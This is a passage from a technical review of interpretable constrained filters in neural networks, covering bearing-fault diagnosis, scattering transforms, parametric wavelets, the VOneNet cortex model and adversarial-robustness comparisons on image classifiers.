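| Bearings not used in training | 63.2 | 54.3 | 87.3 |
| Training bearings in other conditions | 100.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

For Ottawa, only some of the recordings in the middle row come from training bearings, which may be why the gain there is small.

This test used neither WaveletKernelNet nor TFN, and constrained filters might memorise less, but the published accuracies of those two networks can't show that they do. The problem also makes the filters harder to interpret, because a band that identifies one particular bearing or its mounting would look just like a band that reveals damage.

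The practice remains common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight divided samples at random, nine divided them by operating condition, and one did not explain how it divided them.

Known fault frequencies helped when there were few bearings to learn from. On unseen CWRU bearings, a simple classifier that used the envelope's strength at the fault frequencies and a few general measurements scored 85.1, while the best version of the network scored 74.5. The network did better on the other two datasets, but on Paderborn it needed the envelope spectrum as input, which raised its score from 55.1 with raw vibration to 79.6.

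### Another speed, another machine

When a shaft slows down, the fault frequencies fall in proportion, but the machine's resonances stay roughly the same. It can therefore still be correct to describe a filter as tuned to a resonance even when the diagnosis fails because the impacts are weaker and further apart.

Decker and colleagues trained their networks on data from machines running at 1,500 rpm and tested them at 900 rpm, where the outer-ring fault frequency drops from 76.3 to 45.8 Hz. The convolutional network detected 96% of real faults at 1,500 rpm but only 58% at 900 rpm. A simple rule based on energy at the recalculated fault frequency detected 84%, but about a third of its alarms were false, compared with fewer than 1% of the network's. The researchers also set the rule's threshold using the test data, which inflates its results.

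*Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) places its filters at the calculated fault frequencies and their multiples, and changes the set of filters when the shaft speed changes. The frequencies are correct by design if the bearing's dimensions and speed are known.

Machines differ in their resonances, so a band learned on one may be useless on another. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on one machine and tested on another. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did, using a much larger model built on a language model with three billion parameters. The model's input includes the vibration signal, the signal's envelope spectrum, and the bearing's dimensions and speed.

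The model reached 99.4% accuracy when ten bearing datasets were mixed and the samples divided at random. When it was trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, its accuracy averaged 40% and exceeded 50% only once. Telling healthy bearings from damaged ones was easier, with accuracies from 63% to 91%. Even with the bearing's dimensions and the envelope spectrum as input, the model could not reliably identify the type of fault on a new machine.

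It also did poorly at some new speeds on familiar machines. When each speed in one dataset was left out of training in turn, accuracy at the omitted speed was 88% for the lowest, 63% for the highest and 57% for one in between. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop to speeds beyond the training range, but that doesn't explain the 57%, since that speed was within the range.

A few labelled samples from the new machine raised the average accuracy from 40% to 80%. Zou and colleagues took five samples per class in each of up to three operating conditions, so a class could have 15 samples, although they describe this as five per class. They tested the model on the dataset's remaining samples, which probably came from many of the same bearings. Some of the improvement may come from recognising those bearings, and a maintenance engineer would still need to know how well the model works on a replacement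 bearing.

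## Wavelet and Gabor first layers in image classifiers

Engineers can check a trained filter against the calculated rate at which a cracked bearing produces impacts. Image networks have no equivalent check, because nobody can calculate in advance which patterns identify a cat in a photograph. A person can still read a filter's orientation, position and spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel.

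### Stripes instead of tones

A two-dimensional Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, the image counterpart of the filters in LEAF. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026), which puts fixed filters of this kind in front of ordinary image networks, gives a simple version of the formula. Without its constant factor, it is

G(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2π·(x·cos θ + y·sin θ)/λ − φ)

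The angle θ is the direction across the stripes, λ is the combined width in pixels of one light and one dark stripe, and σ sets the size of the patch. Changing the phase φ slides the stripes sideways. At φ = 0, a stripe runs through the middle of the patch, and the filter responds best to a thin line. When the phase shifts by a quarter of a cycle, the boundary between a light and a dark stripe runs through the middle, and the filter responds best to an edge. One of the filters in the study has a λ of 5.66 pixels, which corresponds to a frequency of 0.18 cycles per pixel.

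Spatial frequency in cycles per pixel is less informative about the world than frequency in hertz, because it depends on the camera's distance and the image's size. If a photographer moves twice as far from a zebra, the spatial frequency of its stripes doubles. Shrinking an X-ray from 1,024 to 260 pixels wide raises the frequency of a pattern in it from 0.1 to 0.39 cycles per pixel.

### The scattering transform

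The scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, is a fixed sequence of filters and averages. For a small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a typical version works as follows:

1. Wavelet: filter the image with 16 striped wavelets, at two sizes and eight orientations.
2. Modulus: each wavelet is a pair of filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle. Combine their outputs as LEAF does and take the square root, which gives the local strength of the stripes whether a light or a dark one falls on a given pixel.
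3. Averaging: smooth each map of strengths over about four pixels and keep one value in four in each direction, which leaves a grid of 8 by 8.
4. Repeat: go back to the strength maps of the fine wavelets before averaging, filter them with the coarse wavelets, and apply the modulus and the averaging again.

With ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the two wavelets and φ for the averaging filter, the outputs of the first and second rounds are

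S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

Because of the averaging, the output barely changes when the image shifts slightly, but some detail is lost. The second round recovers some of it by measuring how the strength of fine stripes varies from place to place, much as envelope analysis measures how a bearing's ringing rises and falls. For each colour, the transform produces one smoothed copy of the image, 16 first-round maps and 64 second-round maps. With three colours and 64 grid positions, this gives 15,552 numbers.

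Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, tested what the scattering transform discards. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its scattering output matched that of a real photograph. When the averaging covered up to 16 pixels, the result looked much like the photograph. At 32 and 64 pixels, several corners and borders were wrong even though the two scattering outputs were nearly identical, so later layers could not recover those corners either.

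### Four learned numbers per wavelet

*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), by Gauthier and colleagues, keeps these steps but lets training adjust the wavelets. Each is a Morlet wavelet, which we can write as

ψ = e^(−(a² + γ²b²)/2σ²) · (e^(iξa) − β)

Here a is the distance from the centre across the stripes, and b is the distance along them. The constant β makes the taps add up to zero, so a uniform grey area produces no response. The four learned numbers in each wavelet are σ, ξ, γ and the orientation θ, which sets the direction of a.

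| Learned number | Meaning | Standard value for the finest wavelets |
|---|---|---|
| σ | size of the patch | 0.8 pixels |
| ξ | spatial frequency, in radians per pixel | 2.36 (0.375 cycles per pixel) |
| θ | orientation | eight values, 22.5 degrees apart |
| γ | width of the patch divided by its length | 0.5 |

The aspect ratio γ determines how selective a wavelet is for orientation. According to the formula, a standard wavelet with γ = 0.5 responds half as strongly when the stripes in the image turn by about 18 degrees, and one with γ = 1 does so at about 36 degrees.

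The 16 wavelets have 64 learned parameters, while even the simplest back end, a single weighted sum for each of ten classes, has 155,520 weights. Gauthier and colleagues also tried a version with eight learned parameters, in which all wavelets of the same size share a shape and stay evenly spaced in angle. With up to 1,000 training images and the simple back end, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the 64-parameter version's.

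### Accuracy with few and many images

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent for different numbers of training images. The deeper back end is a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, which the researchers also trained directly on the pixels. In the versions with free taps, the filters start as wavelets, and training then adjusts each tap separately.

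| First stage | Back end | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelets | weighted sum | 36.0 | 48.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| Learned wavelets | weighted sum | 37.8 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 69.6 |
| Free taps | weighted sum | 32.3 | 47.1 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| Fixed wavelets | Wide ResNet | 43.2 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 92.3 |
| Learned wavelets | Wide ResNet | 43.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
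| Free taps | Wide ResNet | 39.2 | 54.1 | 57.6 | 93.0 |
| None | Wide ResNet | 38.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 96.8 |

Learning the wavelets gained about four points with the simple back end with 500 or more training images, and one or two with the Wide ResNet. The ordinary network caught up by 500 images, and with the full training set it made half as many errors as the best scattering version.

The wavelet shape probably doesn't limit the scattering version's performance on the full set, since letting training change the filter taps didn't help. The limit may come from the steps after the filters, which are also fixed and shrink the image to 8 by 8 before it reaches the back end. SincNet's weakness on general sounds also seemed to come from the steps after its filters.

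The advantage was larger on specialised images. With 1,000 chest X-rays, learned wavelets and a Wide ResNet detected COVID-19 with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for fixed wavelets and 88.8% for the Wide ResNet alone. The test set had only 400 X-rays, so the gain from learning the wavelets was about seven images. For photographs of materials such as cloth and wood, with 1,188 training images, the corresponding accuracies were 69.2%, 68.8% and 51.2%, so nearly all the benefit came from using wavelets, whether fixed or learned. None of the ordinary networks were pretrained, although pretraining is the usual remedy for a small dataset.

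### Reading the trained wavelets

Unlike most of LEAF's filters, these wavelets changed visibly. Gauthier and colleagues measured the change by pairing each trained wavelet with a standard one to minimize the total difference. Two wavelets that swap places therefore count as unchanged, which avoids a problem with the measurements on LEAF.

The wavelets became more selective for orientation on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays, but less selective on the materials. The researchers suspect that recognising objects depends more on edges, which have a definite direction, than recognising textures does.

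Differences in training are another possible explanation. The researchers rotated the material images by random angles during training, but not the X-rays. A network that must give the same answer for a cloth at any angle has less use for precise orientations, whatever the nature of textures. They also let the wavelets for materials learn up to ten times as fast as those for X-rays, which may be why the wavelets for materials moved furthest. With the simple back end, the learned wavelets were about as accurate on materials as the fixed ones (66.1% and 66.2%), so moving so far brought little benefit.

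On the full CIFAR-10 set with the simple back end, randomly initialized wavelets reached 57.7% accuracy when frozen and 69.4% when trained. Wavelets trained from the standard initialization reached 69.6%, so training can make up for a poor starting set when there is enough data. The two trained sets still differed considerably. As with LEAF's mel and linear initializations, different filters can give similar accuracy.

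The wavelets also don't depend much on the class labels. The researchers trained another set without labels, by rewarding similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. With a simple classifier trained on 1,000 labelled images, these wavelets reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the supervised ones.

### Fixed wavelets on ImageNet

Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (*Scaling the Scattering Transform*, 2017) had already shown that fixed wavelets could replace the early layers of a network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They fed the output of the scattering transform into a ten-layer network and compared it with networks trained entirely from pixels.

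| Network | Accuracy (%) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9 | 61 million |
| Scattering and 10 learned layers | 68.7 | 12.8 million |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 11.7 million |
| ResNet-200 | 78.3 | 64.7 million |

The hybrid was as accurate as an 18-layer network of similar size, so at this scale the early layers didn't need to be learned. It was much less accurate than the far deeper ResNet-200, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still describes a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks.

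The original results strongly favoured scattering when there was little training data. Trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the hybrid reached 54.7% accuracy and a Wide ResNet reached 46.5%. When Gauthier and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger random alterations of the training images, the hybrid reached 61.7% and the Wide ResNet 63.0%. Better training removed the advantage at that data size, as it did for LEAF.

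The most useful result for readability comes from another model by Oyallon and colleagues, which processes each patch of 16 by 16 pixels separately and combines the patches only in the last layers. It scored 57.0%, about the same as AlexNet. Every input to the first learned layer, which follows the wavelets, has a known scale and orientation, so the researchers could examine how the layer's weights change from one orientation to the next. The weights mostly change slowly, which means the layer has learned to give nearly the same output when a patch is rotated slightly.

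To check this description, they expressed the weights as a sum of slow and fast waves across orientations and set the smallest 80% of the terms to zero. Without retraining, accuracy fell by only about two points. A designed front end can also make the next layer partly readable by labeling its inputs.

### A model of the visual cortex

VOneNet, by contrast, was designed to improve robustness. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's first block with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. The model has 512 Gabor filters, with orientations, frequencies and sizes drawn at random from ranges measured in monkeys. Half imitate simple cells, which pass on only positive responses. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters a quarter of a cycle apart,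 like the modulus in scattering. The model then adds random noise that grows with the response, as in real neurons.

The researchers tested resistance to white-box attacks, in which an attacker who knows the whole network computes tiny pixel changes that cause errors. They also tested resistance to ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The row without noise was calculated from the differences they report.

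| Network | Clean images | White-box attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 trained on attacks | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

VOneNet resisted attacks about as well as a network trained on them, and lost much less accuracy on clean images. Most of this resistance disappears without the noise, but adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the same ranges, instead of following the measurements from monkeys, changed resistance to attacks by only 0.4 points, within the variation between runs.

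Because each filter has a known frequency, the researchers could also remove the filters in a chosen frequency range and retrain the network. They measure frequency in cycles per degree of vision and assume that an image spans eight degrees, or 28 pixels per degree. Removing the filters above two cycles per degree, which detect stripes that repeat in less than about 14 pixels, lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.7 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points. Removing the filters below two cycles per degree left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. These results are direct evidence about which frequencies the network needs, although retraining lets the back end compensate for the missing filters.

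### Stronger attacks

The attacks were very weak. One type changed each pixel by at most one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and its weaker version by at most a quarter of a level. The meta-review that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper mentions reviewers' concerns about how the researchers assessed robustness, and calls the gain on corrupted images marginal.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight levels, a common limit. They used a small three-layer network and also tried the scattering transform as its front end. PGD is a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, and AutoAttack is a collection of attacks. Accuracies are in percent, and random guessing would score 10.

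| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with its noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Scattering with uniform noise | 50.8 | 24.0 | 41.4 |
| Scattering without noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary network trained on attacks | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

A network's robustness is best measured by its lowest score across attacks, and the V1 model did no better than chance under PGD. Its higher score under AutoAttack probably means that the noise made that attack less effective. Noisy scattering had a lowest score of 24.0%, close to the 26.2% of the network trained on adversarial examples, but it lost seven points of accuracy on clean images.

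Su and Kempe conclude that wavelets can replace the model of the cortex, but their comparison is not quite even. The same uniform noise cut clean accuracy from 76.4% to 50.8% for scattering but only from 64.4% to 64.1% for the V1 model. The noise must have been much larger relative to scattering's outputs, so scattering's lead may come from stronger noise. Without noise, both sets of fixed filters failed completely, which shows that knowing exactly what a first layer computes does not make the network hard to fool.

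*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* also tested whether using the V1 model as AlexNet's first layer would make its vision more human-like. In a version trained partly on blurred images, the V1 layer made no significant difference to how well the network recognised filtered images or overall shapes.

### Ordinary networks learn similar filters

Many image networks learn striped filters without any constraint. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* fits a Gabor function to each first-layer filter of a trained network. The average correlation between filter and fit was 0.89, so the Gabor formula accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in a filter's weights. An extra layer at the front of the network helped produce this result, and without it some filters became round blobs with no orientation.

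Most photographs consist of fairly smooth areas separated by edges, and the edges carry much of the information about shape. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) explains that a Gabor filter responds weakly in most places and strongly at edges that match its orientation. A few dozen such filters therefore summarise a patch efficiently, which is why training on almost any task with natural images tends to produce them.

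Image filters are also easier to interpret without a constraint. A plot of a free 11 by 11 pixel filter shows stripes whose angle a reader can estimate by eye. A plot of 251 audio taps shows only a ripple, and finding its frequency content requires a calculation. For images, a Gabor constraint therefore mainly replaces a good estimate with an exact number, whereas in speech it replaced some filters that had no short description. The Gabor constraint is more useful when there are too few images for free filters to learn clean shapes.

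### Keeping the meaning during training

Fixed wavelets are still used for specialised images. *Beyond classification* (2026), a study of merging galaxies, includes a network whose first stage is a fixed scattering transform with eight orientations, followed by learned layers. The stated reason is that the transform already tolerates small shifts and distortions, so the network doesn't have to learn that tolerance.

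Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, give training more freedom than Parametric Scattering Networks does. They start with a network whose weights compute the scattering transform exactly. Ordinary training could move the weights anywhere, and that description would no longer apply, so they limit the total distance R that the weights may travel. Under a stability condition, they prove a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound is proportional to R divided by the square root of the number of training images, so four times as many images allow twice the distance for the same bound.

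Keeping the network's weights close to their starting values preserves the description only approximately, and a small total distance could still include a large change in a few important weights. A Morlet wavelet with four learned numbers avoids this problem because it remains a patch of stripes with a definite angle however much those numbers change. The method by Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues can cover more layers, but its description can be trusted only while the network stays close to its starting point.

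### From orientations to objects

A first-layer filter that detects edges at 45 degrees and 0.2 cycles per pixel responds to a cat's ear, a gabled roof and the wing of an aircraft. Its orientation and frequency describe the filter correctly but don't identify the object in the picture. A frequency band in audio can be more specific, because a steady hum at a known frequency may come from only one machine in the building.

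On CIFAR-10, accuracy depends heavily on the layers that follow the filters. The model classified 69.6% of the photographs correctly with learned wavelets and a single linear layer, and 93.6% with a Wide ResNet behind the same kind of wavelets. The larger model has 22.6 million parameters, of which 64 describe the wavelets. Oyallon and colleagues attribute the gap to variation that isn't geometric. The scattering transform handles small shifts and distortions, but two chairs can differ in other ways, and the later layers have to learn what they have in common.

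Making every filter readable would not be enough to explain how a classifier tells images apart. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes an image classifier whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets in every layer. Training adjusts only the final classifier and the weights that mix channels in each layer. A person could draw every filter before training begins, but whatever distinguishes a cat from a roof would be in the mixing weights.
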